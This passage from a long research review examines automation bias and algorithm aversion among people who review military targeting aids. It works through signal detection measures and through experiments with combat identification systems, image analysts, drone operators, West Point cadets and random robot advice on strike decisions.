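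Cummings, an engineer who has written mainly about military interfaces, adds that a machine can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do. Her example is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Staff who switch off life support on its recommendation can tell themselves that the computer made the decision. Cummings argues that physical distance strengthens the effect, and cites Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. She reports that 70% refused when they could see the person, compared with 35% when they could not. A human gave the orders in these experiments, so they are evidence about the effect of distance but not of machines.

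*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, software offered them one, two, four or all six of the possible actions, and they could also reject them all. People offered one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but there was no significant difference among those offered two, four or six. The one-action condition is the most similar to reviewing a flag, because the only choice is to accept or reject. But rejecting the action left the drone in trouble, whereas an analyst who rejects a flag can often wait for more information. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, not whether they followed wrong advice more often.

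These explanations are hard to separate. Having to justify a decision reduced errors in the flight simulation. That fits the shortcut explanation, because people worked harder, but it also fits moral buffering, because they could no longer leave the blame with the machine.

### Why a more reliable aid can let more errors through

People who review a classifier that is usually right have little reason to check its output and few mistakes to learn from, so they are less likely to notice when it is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 flags from a classifier are wrong. The reviewer expects mistakes, looks carefully and catches 8, so 2 get through. The developers then improve the classifier until only 5 flags in 100 are wrong. The reviewer relaxes and catches 1, so 4 get through.

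The number of wrong flags that get through is the total number of wrong flags multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. In the example, the number of wrong flags halved, but the share missed rose from 20% to 80%. If the developers had cut the wrong flags to one in 100, at most one could have got through, even if the reviewer checked nothing. A better classifier is likely to make its reviewer worse at catching errors, but this cancels out the improvement only if vigilance falls faster than the error rate.

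*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people with and without an automated aid on the same events. The aid caused omission errors that people did not make without it, but it modestly reduced other mistakes across all the events it handled correctly.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) conclude in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that time limits, workload and stress can either increase or reduce automation bias. One reason to expect more of it in an emergency is that time pressure and workload make shortcuts more attractive and leave less attention for checking. Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it made their estimates considerably worse when they did. That result is hard to apply to flags, because a reviewer approves or rejects a flag instead of making an estimate.

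### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In the classic study of algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it clearly does better than a human. Carla did this when she rejected a correct flag because the machine had been wrong about a schoolteacher the week before.

High stakes seem to make aversion to algorithms more common. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) described various decisions to participants and found more aversion when the consequences were more serious. The serious cases included driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files, but these also differed from the other cases in ways besides their stakes. A later laboratory experiment, *When it really matters* (2026),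 also found that people were less willing to use an algorithm for especially important decisions, even though it was recognisably better than a human expert.

Consumers show a similar pattern. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports a meta-analysis which found that people strongly prefer human advice when they have to act on it, but see AI advice as equally valid when they only have to judge it. If officers behave the same way, a survey of their opinions of a system could underestimate how often they would reject its flags.

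Moral buffering suggests the opposite, since people would feel more relief in leaving a decision to a machine when the possible outcome is worse. The two ideas may apply to different situations. Participants in the aversion experiments could choose whether to use the algorithm, whereas a military reviewer usually receives the flag regardless and has to take responsibility for overruling it.

### Bias or sensible reliance

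A reviewer who follows wrong advice from a machine is not necessarily biased. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and nothing in the file suggests an error, agreeing with it is reasonable, even though the reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's output. Evidence that exists somewhere in the system counts only if a person with the right expertise could find it and recognise what it means with reasonable effort.

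On this view, an analyst who ignores a call log on the screen may be biased, but not one who never received the log or whose superiors allow no time to open it. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to Israel's Lavender system, whose flags staff reportedly approved in about 20 seconds each. They argue that if the staff had no realistic chance to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. That moves the blame from the reviewer to whoever set the pace, but the people wrongly flagged are in the same danger.

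Rejecting correct advice can also be sensible, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose a commander considers attacking a civilian nine times as bad as leaving a fighter alone. Approving a flag then makes sense only if the person is more than 90% likely to be a fighter. A reviewer who rejects flags that are 80% likely to be right will reject many fighters, but this is caution, not algorithm aversion. (The law sets no such ratio.)

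### Four outcomes and two reviewers

Measuring reliance requires knowing both whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the flag and whether the flag was right, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Flag is right | Flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Correct use | Commission error |
| **Reviewer rejects** | Correct advice rejected | Correct rejection |

The table covers only people the software flagged. It leaves out omission errors because the reviewer never sees a fighter the classifier missed.

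Suppose two reviewers, Hana and Ivo, each receive the same 100 flags. Investigators later establish that 80 were right and 20 were wrong.

| | Right flags approved (of 80) | Wrong flags approved (of 20) | All flags approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hana | 76 | 4 | 80% | 95% |
| Ivo | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |

Hana and Ivo both agree with the software 80% of the time, so a log of approvals would show no difference between them. But Hana catches 16 of the 20 wrong flags, and Ivo catches only four. Ivo approves 80% of the right flags and 80% of the wrong ones, so he can't tell them apart. The flags he approves are no more accurate than the full list, so his review does no better than rejecting a fifth of the flags at random.

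A high agreement rate therefore does not prove bias. If all 100 flags had been right, a perfect reviewer would have approved every one. In war, an army rarely learns which flags were right, so agreement may be all it can measure.

Approval times have a similar weakness. If a file takes five minutes to read, a reviewer who approves it in 20 seconds didn't read it in that time, but may have read it the day before. A long review doesn't prove much either. Ben spent his time confirming that the phone was Christo's. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who received a bare AI recommendation took 29 seconds on average, while people who explored the evidence without one took 48.5. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

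Even when all four outcomes are known, the error rate depends on which trials are counted. Ivo followed wrong advice in 16 trials, which is 16% of all 100 trials, 80% of the 20 trials where the advice was wrong, and 20% of his 80 approvals. He also rejected correct advice in 16 trials, so his over-reliance and under-reliance are both 16% of all trials, even though he followed 80% of the wrong advice and rejected only 20% of the correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials. That is a share of all trials, not the chance that someone follows incorrect advice once it appears.

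The table also can't show whether the flag changed anyone's mind. Suppose Ivo had first studied the files without the flags and still approved 10 of those 16 people. At most six of his mistakes would then be due to the software. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten counted every case of following wrong advice as over-reliance, while another ten looked only at cases where the person's first judgment differed from the machine's. Ivo would have 16 cases of over-reliance by the first method and six by the second.

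When researchers record a person's first judgment, the person often sticks to it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgments on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and rejected its wrong advice 80% of the time. This looks more like aversion to AI advice than automation bias. But military reviewers often see the machine's flag before the evidence, so they have no first judgment to stick to.

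### Skill and readiness to say "target"

Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and the criterion separately, whereas an error rate combines them. Sensitivity is a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The criterion is the amount of evidence the person requires before saying "target". A reviewer can approve more civilians as targets because of either poor sensitivity or a low criterion, and the remedies differ.

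Both can be calculated from two of the rates in Hana's and Ivo's results. The hit rate H is the share of right flags approved, and the false alarm rate F is the share of wrong flags approved:

sensitivity (d′) = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion (c) = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64 and 20% becomes −0.84. Hana's hit rate is 95% and her false alarm rate is 20%, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of −0.4. The negative criterion means she leans towards approving. Ivo's two rates are equal, so his sensitivity is zero.

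A third reviewer, Jun, approves 64 of the 80 right flags and one of the 20 wrong ones. His sensitivity is also about 2.5, so he tells the two groups apart as well as Hana does. His criterion is +0.4, which means he requires more evidence before approving a flag. As a result, he approves three fewer civilians and rejects 12 more fighters than Hana does. An order to reject doubtful cases might make Hana more like Jun, but training her to read call logs would not.

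A machine's advice can shift people's criterion without improving their sensitivity. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with simulated AI advice that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations required less evidence to say that a theme was present than people without AI, but were no better at telling real themes from false ones. Those who received recommendations alone, or with explanations, also required less evidence as the experiment went on. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The lower criterion did not reduce overall accuracy, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Word puzzles differ greatly from targeting, but a reviewer who made the same shift when checking people flagged as targets would approve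 more civilians.

An aid can also improve sensitivity, for instance by sharpening a blurred image so that an analyst can see that an apparent rifle is a shovel. Sensitivity depends on the information the reviewer receives as well as on the reviewer's skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring AI as looking for cues that something is wrong, and these cues have to be accessible, observable and timely. Even an excellent analyst can't use the fact that all six of Christo's calls went to his brother if the file leaves it out.

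Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring people only on how many of a machine's mistakes they catch rewards suspicion. A reviewer who rejected all 100 flags would get a perfect score for catching the 20 wrong ones, despite also rejecting the 80 flags that correctly identified fighters.

The number of wrong approvals also depends on how many flags were wrong. Suppose Hana moves to a territory where only 16% of flags are right and keeps the same sensitivity and criterion. Of the next 100 people flagged, she approves about 15 of the 16 fighters and about 17 of the 84 others. Now more than half of the people she approves are not fighters, although she reviews as well as before.

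## Laboratory experiments on target recognition aids

In a laboratory, researchers decide in advance which objects are targets and how often the aid will be wrong, so they can score every answer and calculate sensitivity and the criterion, as for Hana and Ivo. Many of the military experiments date from the 2000s and used simpler aids than today's classifiers. Participants looked for vehicles, mines or simulated soldiers, and none had to work out who belonged to an armed group.

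### "Friend" or "unknown"

A combat identification aid helps a soldier tell friends from enemies before firing. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, a Canadian defence research report, Bryant (2009) describes a two-part aid. An interrogator on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the device reports "unknown".

A "friend" response is close to conclusive, because an enemy would need a working friendly transponder to produce it. An "unknown" response is much weaker evidence, and it is easy to misread because the device checks whether the target is a friend, while the soldier wants to know whether it is an enemy. If everyone present is either a friend or an enemy, "unknown" is good evidence of an enemy, but it becomes poor evidence when civilians are present.

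Suppose a soldier meets 100 figures on a training range, 50 friends and 50 enemies, and 10 of the friends have broken transponders. The device reports "unknown" for 60 figures, of whom 50 (83%) are enemies. The soldier then patrols a village with 50 friends, 45 civilians and 5 enemies, where 10 of the friends again have broken transponders. The device works as well as it did on the range and again reports "unknown" for 60 people, but only 5 of them (8%) are enemies.

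Dzindolet and colleagues were already studying misuse and disuse of combat identification systems in 2001. Later in the decade, Jamieson, Wang, Neyedli and Hollands ran three experiments for the Canadian project. They first needed a way to tell over-reliance from sensible reliance. A soldier who shoots more readily after seeing "unknown" may be quite right to do so, if most unknown targets are enemies. Their solution was to calculate the best possible criterion for each condition and compare it with the one each participant used. The best criterion depends on the share of enemies and on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If both mistakes count equally, and p is the probability that an unknown target is an enemy, signal detection theory gives:

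best criterion = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

On the training range, p is 83%. For a soldier with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5, the best criterion is about −1.1, so the soldier should shoot readily. A soldier with a criterion of −1.5 over-relies on the device, and one with −0.5 under-relies on it. In the village, p is 8% and the best criterion is +1.6, so the soldier should hold fire unless the evidence is strong. A soldier who kept the training range's criterion in the village would shoot nearly all of the five enemies, but also about 34 of the 55 civilians and friends whom the device calls unknown. Since shooting a civilian is worse than missing an enemy, the best criterion there would be even stricter.

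### Telling users how reliable the aid is

The first Canadian experiment tested whether people would rely on the aid more appropriately if they knew its reliability. Participants had difficulty estimating the reliability on their own. Those who were told it trusted and relied on the aid to an appropriate degree. Bryant does not report the size of this effect.

Participants who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated, which Bryant takes as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. Correlations can't establish that order, because people who relied on the aid and did well may have come to trust it as a result.

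The second experiment checked whether the simulated aids resembled real prototypes closely enough. Changing how users activated the aid, or the form of its answer, affected their trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. The third experiment, described in a paper by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, compared ways of displaying reliability. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when they had a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when one display showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two appeared separately. A soldier who has to look in two places may act on the identification without checking its reliability.

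These results are encouraging for anyone who designs a screen for reviewing flags, but the experimenters could give participants the true reliability because they had set it themselves. If a soldier learns on the training range that "unknown" means "enemy" 83% of the time, that figure is correct for the range but will be badly wrong in the village.

Soldiers also draw on their briefing and on what they can see. In another experiment for the Canadian project, 28 reservists patrolled a virtual village and judged whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some blocks of trials, the instructions warned of a general threat. After these warnings, the reservists reported more enemies but did not find significantly more of the real ones. Their false alarms rose slightly, an effect Bryant calls marginal. If the effect is real, a briefing can make soldiers more likely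 to report an enemy without making them better at recognising one.

In another experiment by Bryant and Smith, participants had to shoot only enemies, whom they could recognise by uniform, equipment and the identification system. When friends might carry a conspicuous feature that usually belonged to enemies, participants tended to shoot more friends. When the enemies' features were uncertain instead, participants shot fewer enemies but no more friends. The first situation is more worrying for reviewers of flags on people, because many civilians share features with fighters.

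### Expert analysts with good and poor aids

Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, tested 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts worked with synthetic aperture radar images, which are detailed and can be taken from a long distance, but look nothing like photographs and are hard to read. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of military targets and distractors, and the analysts marked every object they thought was a target. In half of the blocks of trials, a simulated aid had already drawn red rectangles around some objects.

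Setter and colleagues told the analysts the aid's precision, meaning the share of the rectangles that marked real targets. It was 80%, 50% or 33%. Because some images were harder than others, each block with the aid had a matching block of mirror images without it.

| Precision of the aid | Targets marked, without aid | Targets marked, with aid | Distractors marked, without aid | Distractors marked, with aid |
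|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

The analysts found more targets with the good aid but also marked more distractors. They marked fewer of both with the poor aid, and the middling one made almost no difference. Setter and colleagues conclude that the aid's reliability changed the analysts' criterion, not their ability to identify targets. Average sensitivity was somewhat higher with the good aid than without it (1.79 against 1.58), but the aid's effect on sensitivity did not vary significantly with its reliability. An experiment with 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement.

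The analysts adjusted in a sensible direction, since it is reasonable to accept more marks from an aid that is usually right. But with the poor aid, they found fewer targets than they had alone. If a missed target is as bad as a false mark, and an image contains equal numbers of targets and distractors, they would have done better to ignore the aid. They may have rejected correct rectangles, or become more cautious about every object. The published rates cover whole images, so they don't show which of these happened.

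Setter and colleagues suggest that the changing criterion could be useful. If an aid gave a separate confidence level for each object, analysts could be lenient about the likely targets and strict about the doubtful ones, and would find more targets without making more false alarms. This depends on the confidence levels being accurate. That seems achievable for vehicles, since a developer can take radar images of a known tank. A classifier that scores people usually has no examples with such certain labels to train on.

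### What a box does to the rest of the picture

Some aids mark where something is and leave the user to identify it. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers looked for simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, in day and night conditions. The aid improved detection, especially at night. The soldiers were also better at telling hostile figures from friendly ones when the aid had marked them.

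In some conditions the aid was more likely to detect hostile figures, and in others friendly ones. Whether such an aid marks a figure is a hint about the figure's identity, even though the aid doesn't label anyone as an enemy. Suppose it marks 90% of hostile figures and 60% of friendly ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Then 60% of the marked figures are hostile, compared with 20% of the unmarked ones. If the aid has the opposite bias, a marked figure is more likely to be friendly. The box looks the same in both cases, so users can't use the hint properly unless they know which type of figure the aid is more likely to detect.

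The soldiers shifted their criterion for marked figures in the right direction as the aid's bias changed, but not far enough, a pattern psychologists call "sluggish beta". This is milder than automation bias and closer to its opposite. Justin Hollands, a researcher at Defence Research and Development Canada who worked on this kind of aid, told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it.

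A box also draws attention away from everything outside it. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens had 16 military personnel pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets. The display pointed out some of the targets, and its cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. In a doctoral thesis on the same kind of cue, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

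People noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were only partly reliable. An aid that is always right about the objects it marks can therefore cause more omission errors elsewhere on the screen. Testing the aid alone would not reveal this, because its output is correct and the person makes the mistake. Similarly, a drone operator could follow a correctly marked truck and never see a child beside it. However, the participants were looking for things to report, and an operator with orders to look for civilians might do better.

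The problem persists with newer displays. In *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), 56 participants searched for targets using sometimes incorrect cues in an augmented-reality headset. The cues generally made searches faster and more accurate, but participants sometimes relied on them too much.

### What people say about trust

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tried to create different levels of trust in a target identification system. They recruited 22 US Army drone operators and used the Army's flight simulator. The system's alerts were correct 90% of the time for 11 operators and 70% of the time for the other 11. During a 60-minute mission, each operator looked for an important individual in an area busy with civilians. As a second task, the operator confirmed or denied the system's alerts that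 an enemy armoured personnel carrier was present.

The groups did not differ significantly in trust on two standard questionnaires. Wilson and colleagues had planned for a large effect, of one standard deviation, but measured less than a fifth of that. They also could not recruit the 34 operators they wanted because of the pandemic, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The operators may also have hardly noticed the errors. An operator who received ten alerts in the hour would have seen one false alert from the better system and three from the worse one, and the Canadian participants had trouble estimating reliability too.

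The groups did differ on two individual questions: operators with the better system were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. The gap in trust was also widest among the most tired operators, many of whom had started the experiment after working more than 12 hours that day. Wilson and colleagues call this a key finding and suggest that fatigue makes people more sensitive to a system's accuracy. The evidence is weak, because dividing 22 people by two systems and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, and when researchers examine many questions, a few differences will appear by chance.

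Operators' stated trust in a system is also an uncertain guide to how they use it. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggested targets, but their results cover only what the operators said. In 2026 the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, which had also run the drone study, reported that aviators' answers about trust were not enough to predict how they used automation. A higher workload made them comply with it more. The aviators were doing tasks such as tracking and managing resources, so the result may not carry over to recognising targets, but it is still a reason not to judge a targeting system by asking its users whether they trust it.

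In a Canadian experiment on sonar images, trust in an automated aid did not depend on whether it mostly gave false alarms or mostly missed mines. Fifty psychology students looked for mines in 340 images of the seabed. They gave a first answer, saw advice from the aid and from a supposed human teammate, whose advice also came from the computer, and then answered again. The aid was wrong on about 31% of the images for every student. For one group, it gave false alarms on 25% of images and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other group these rates were reversed.

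Trust in the aid fell in both groups during the session, with no significant difference between them. The group with fewer false alarms trusted the human teammate more, and it was the only group whose confidence in their own ability grew. This is probably because the students never learned which answers were right. A student could notice a mine that the aid had missed and take credit for it, but a false alarm on a murky image looked much like a correct alarm. Reviewers of flags on people often lack this feedback too.

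Newer work has taken these questions to other tasks. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) describes an experiment on whether the type of error made by a drone collision-avoidance aid affects trust and dependence. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied people controlling drones meant to fly alongside fighter pilots.

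### A soldier's word against a drone's

The sonar students could weigh the machine against a colleague, which most experiments do not allow. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) made choosing between the two the whole task. Their participants were 37 French military student pilots, aged 20 to 28, and 37 operational pilots and navigators, aged 29 to 46, with real experience of close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies on the ground near friendly troops.

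On each of 64 trials, a participant saw a description of the target and two satellite images of different places. One image came from a controller, a soldier who guides the aircraft from the ground, and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a reliability label of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The participant had five seconds to choose the image that showed the enemy target.

| | Students | Operational aircrew |
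|---|---:|---:|
| Chose the controller when he was more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Chose the AI when it was more reliable | 63% | 72% |
| Chose the controller when both were equally reliable | 60% | 71% |

Both groups usually chose the more reliable source, but did so more consistently when it was human. When the two labels were equal, the operational aircrew clearly preferred the controller. The students' preference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between the two groups. Marchand and colleagues had expected the older and more experienced aircrew to favour the AI, but found the opposite.

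They conclude that automation bias was absent. That holds for the choice they offered, but Ana had no human colleague to choose over the software. A person can prefer humans to machines and still accept whatever a machine produces when it is the only source. The aircrew may also have had good reasons for their choice, since they had worked with controllers on real missions and knew the AI only from a percentage on a screen.

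The aversion could still reduce accuracy. If the AI is 90% reliable and the controller 50%, a crew that chooses the controller in 28% of cases will be right about 79% of the time, compared with 90% if it always follows the AI. These figures are calculated, not measured, because the experiment had no correct answers. Marchand and colleagues had matched the images so that each was equally likely to be chosen, and participants received no evidence that the reliability labels were true. Some of the labels could not have been true of these trials, because the two sources always disagreed about the place and so could not both be right 90% of the time.

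### From marked vehicles to flagged people

These experiments can establish cause, which is their great strength. The Israeli analysts saw comparable images with and without the aid, so it is reasonable to attribute the 13-point rise in targets found to the good aid and its label. Records from a real operation would rarely support such a conclusion, because an army tends to use its software on different cases from those its analysts handle alone.

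The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to war, where targets may be far rarer. Suppose an analyst with the good aid kept the rates from the Israeli experiment but faced 1,000 objects, of which only 20 were targets. The analyst would mark about 14 targets and 268 other objects with the aid, and about 12 and 173 without it. The aid would add two or three correct marks and about 94 false ones. In practice the rates would probably change, since the aid would have many more chances to be wrong, and an analyst who rarely saw a target might demand more evidence before marking one.

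The participants also had little at stake. The French aircrew imagined a mission with friendly troops nearby, but a wrong click harmed nobody, and no superior was waiting for the answer. A real reviewer might be stricter for fear of killing a civilian, or less strict for fear of letting an attacker escape. The sessions were short too, and an hour in a simulator can't reproduce months of reviewing flags that nearly always seem right.

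The largest gap is in what the participants had to recognise. A radar image of a tank contains evidence about whether the object is a tank, and a figure in a virtual village is an enemy because the experimenter gave it an enemy's uniform, but nothing in Christo's file settles whether he is a member. To test reviewers on such files, an experimenter would need cases in which someone had established membership independently of the records the classifier uses.

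## Simulated targeting decisions by the public, cadets and soldiers

In five recent studies that come closer to the decision to attack, participants sorted aircraft into friends and enemies, approved or refused strikes, or fired at people on a screen, with help from an AI or something presented as one. The results appear to conflict at first. In one study, people changed their answer in about two-thirds of the cases where a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. In another, AI labels on a video made no detectable difference. In a third, soldiers were less willing to approve strikes based on intelligence from an AI than on intelligence from humans.

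### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Russia, China and Australia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then keep their answer or change it.

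The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random under either description, so the "extensively tested" adviser and the one still in testing were both right about half the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people's use of AI advice to depend on how much they knew about AI, in line with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining quiz answers, exposure to AI, and experience with programming and AI applications. The results fit the expected pattern. People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% as background increased, then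 fell to 16% at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and more balanced reliance among those who know the most.

The evidence for the curve is weakest for the fall at high scores. The 16% appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score of 1, but the highest score in the summary of the data is 0.86, for which the same equation gives about 19%. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

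The curve also includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who ignored all advice would score 0%, so a low score does not necessarily reflect good judgment. A smaller result, about people who did badly in the practice rounds, is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among those with little AI background, about half of the changes that affected accuracy turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most.

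Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Participants also changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. They were most likely to defer to a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they deferred more often to an AI than to a human.

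Many participants may have been guessing. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, with no time limit and nothing hidden, when guessing would average 2.5. A person who clicks at random will change about half of their answers, and the survey would count those changes as responses to the advice.

### What the cadets' percentages count

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They thought officers in a hurry might rely on a machine said to be accurate, but that military education might instead teach them when to question it.

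The main results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds with wrong advice (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

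The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including the roughly half with correct advice. The modelled rates cover only the rounds with wrong advice, so they are about twice as high.

Even these rates understate how often people abandon a right answer when a machine contradicts them, because they seem to include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed with it. If first answers were right as often as in practice (77% for the cadets and 52% for the public), excluding those rounds raises the rates to about 11% for cadets and 35% for the public. If first answers were right more often than that, the rates would be closer to 8% and 18%.

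The cadets still did better than the public after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. They suggest that West Point's teaching on decision-making and AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Their model gives this explanation limited support, since people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. But they tested for a steady rise or fall, so they could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey.

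The cadets' attitudes may matter more than their knowledge. They were more excited about AI than the public but more doubtful of its accuracy. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The cadets earned a small course bonus for taking part, and they may have tried harder, given that the public's practice scores were close to guessing.

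Kahn and colleagues call the rejection of correct advice "algorithm aversion" and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. For example, a cadet who is sure she saw a tapered wing may keep her answer whether a person or an algorithm disagrees with her.

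A more serious problem is that the count of rejections almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to change anything. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds would have had correct advice, and the count of rejections is 229. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice, although they got 77% right in practice. The 44% and 45% therefore can't be used as rates of aversion or to show that aversion is more common than automation bias.

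Cadets were also more likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on such descriptions would be sensible if the army tested its software honestly. In the experiment, though, the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was, so the result shows that cadets believed what they read but not that they could tell a good adviser from a bad one.

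### Random advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) also let people answer, hear advice and answer again, but removed the evidence before the first answer. They ran one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight grey images one after another, each for 650 milliseconds. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

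A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The task included a reminder that mistakes could mean the suffering and death of children, and participants said afterwards that they had taken it seriously.

| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
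| Reversed the decision on killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer. When it disagreed, participants' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. Most of the effect came from the disagreement itself. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. Online, participants changed 65% of their answers when a machine that responded only through a text box disagreed, compared with 68% when a talking humanoid did.

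Participants were somewhat less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. This reluctance gives civilians a little protection, but a reviewer who defers to a machine in most disagreements would still approve many of its wrong flags.

The robot's advice was worthless, so given its real reliability, following it was over-reliance. Participants had almost no way to discover this, because the experiment never told them which answers were right, and 12 trials were too few to judge the robot by how often it disagreed with them. Two independent judges who are each right 72% of the time would agree on about seven trials in 12, and a robot that agrees at random would agree on about six.

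Their choice also made sense given what they believed. People who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answer. In the online experiment, those who deferred also thought the robot was better at the task than they were (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). They had little basis for this mistaken belief beyond the robot's statement that it was programmed to process images, and the robot had also said that it could be wrong.

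Many of these reversals would not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, which requires contrary evidence that the person could have found. The image on the screen no longer showed whether it was a target, so the participant's only evidence was a fading memory. The experiment is still relevant to military review, because a reviewer whose file contains nothing decisive may be just as unsure.

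### Labels over a scene in plain view

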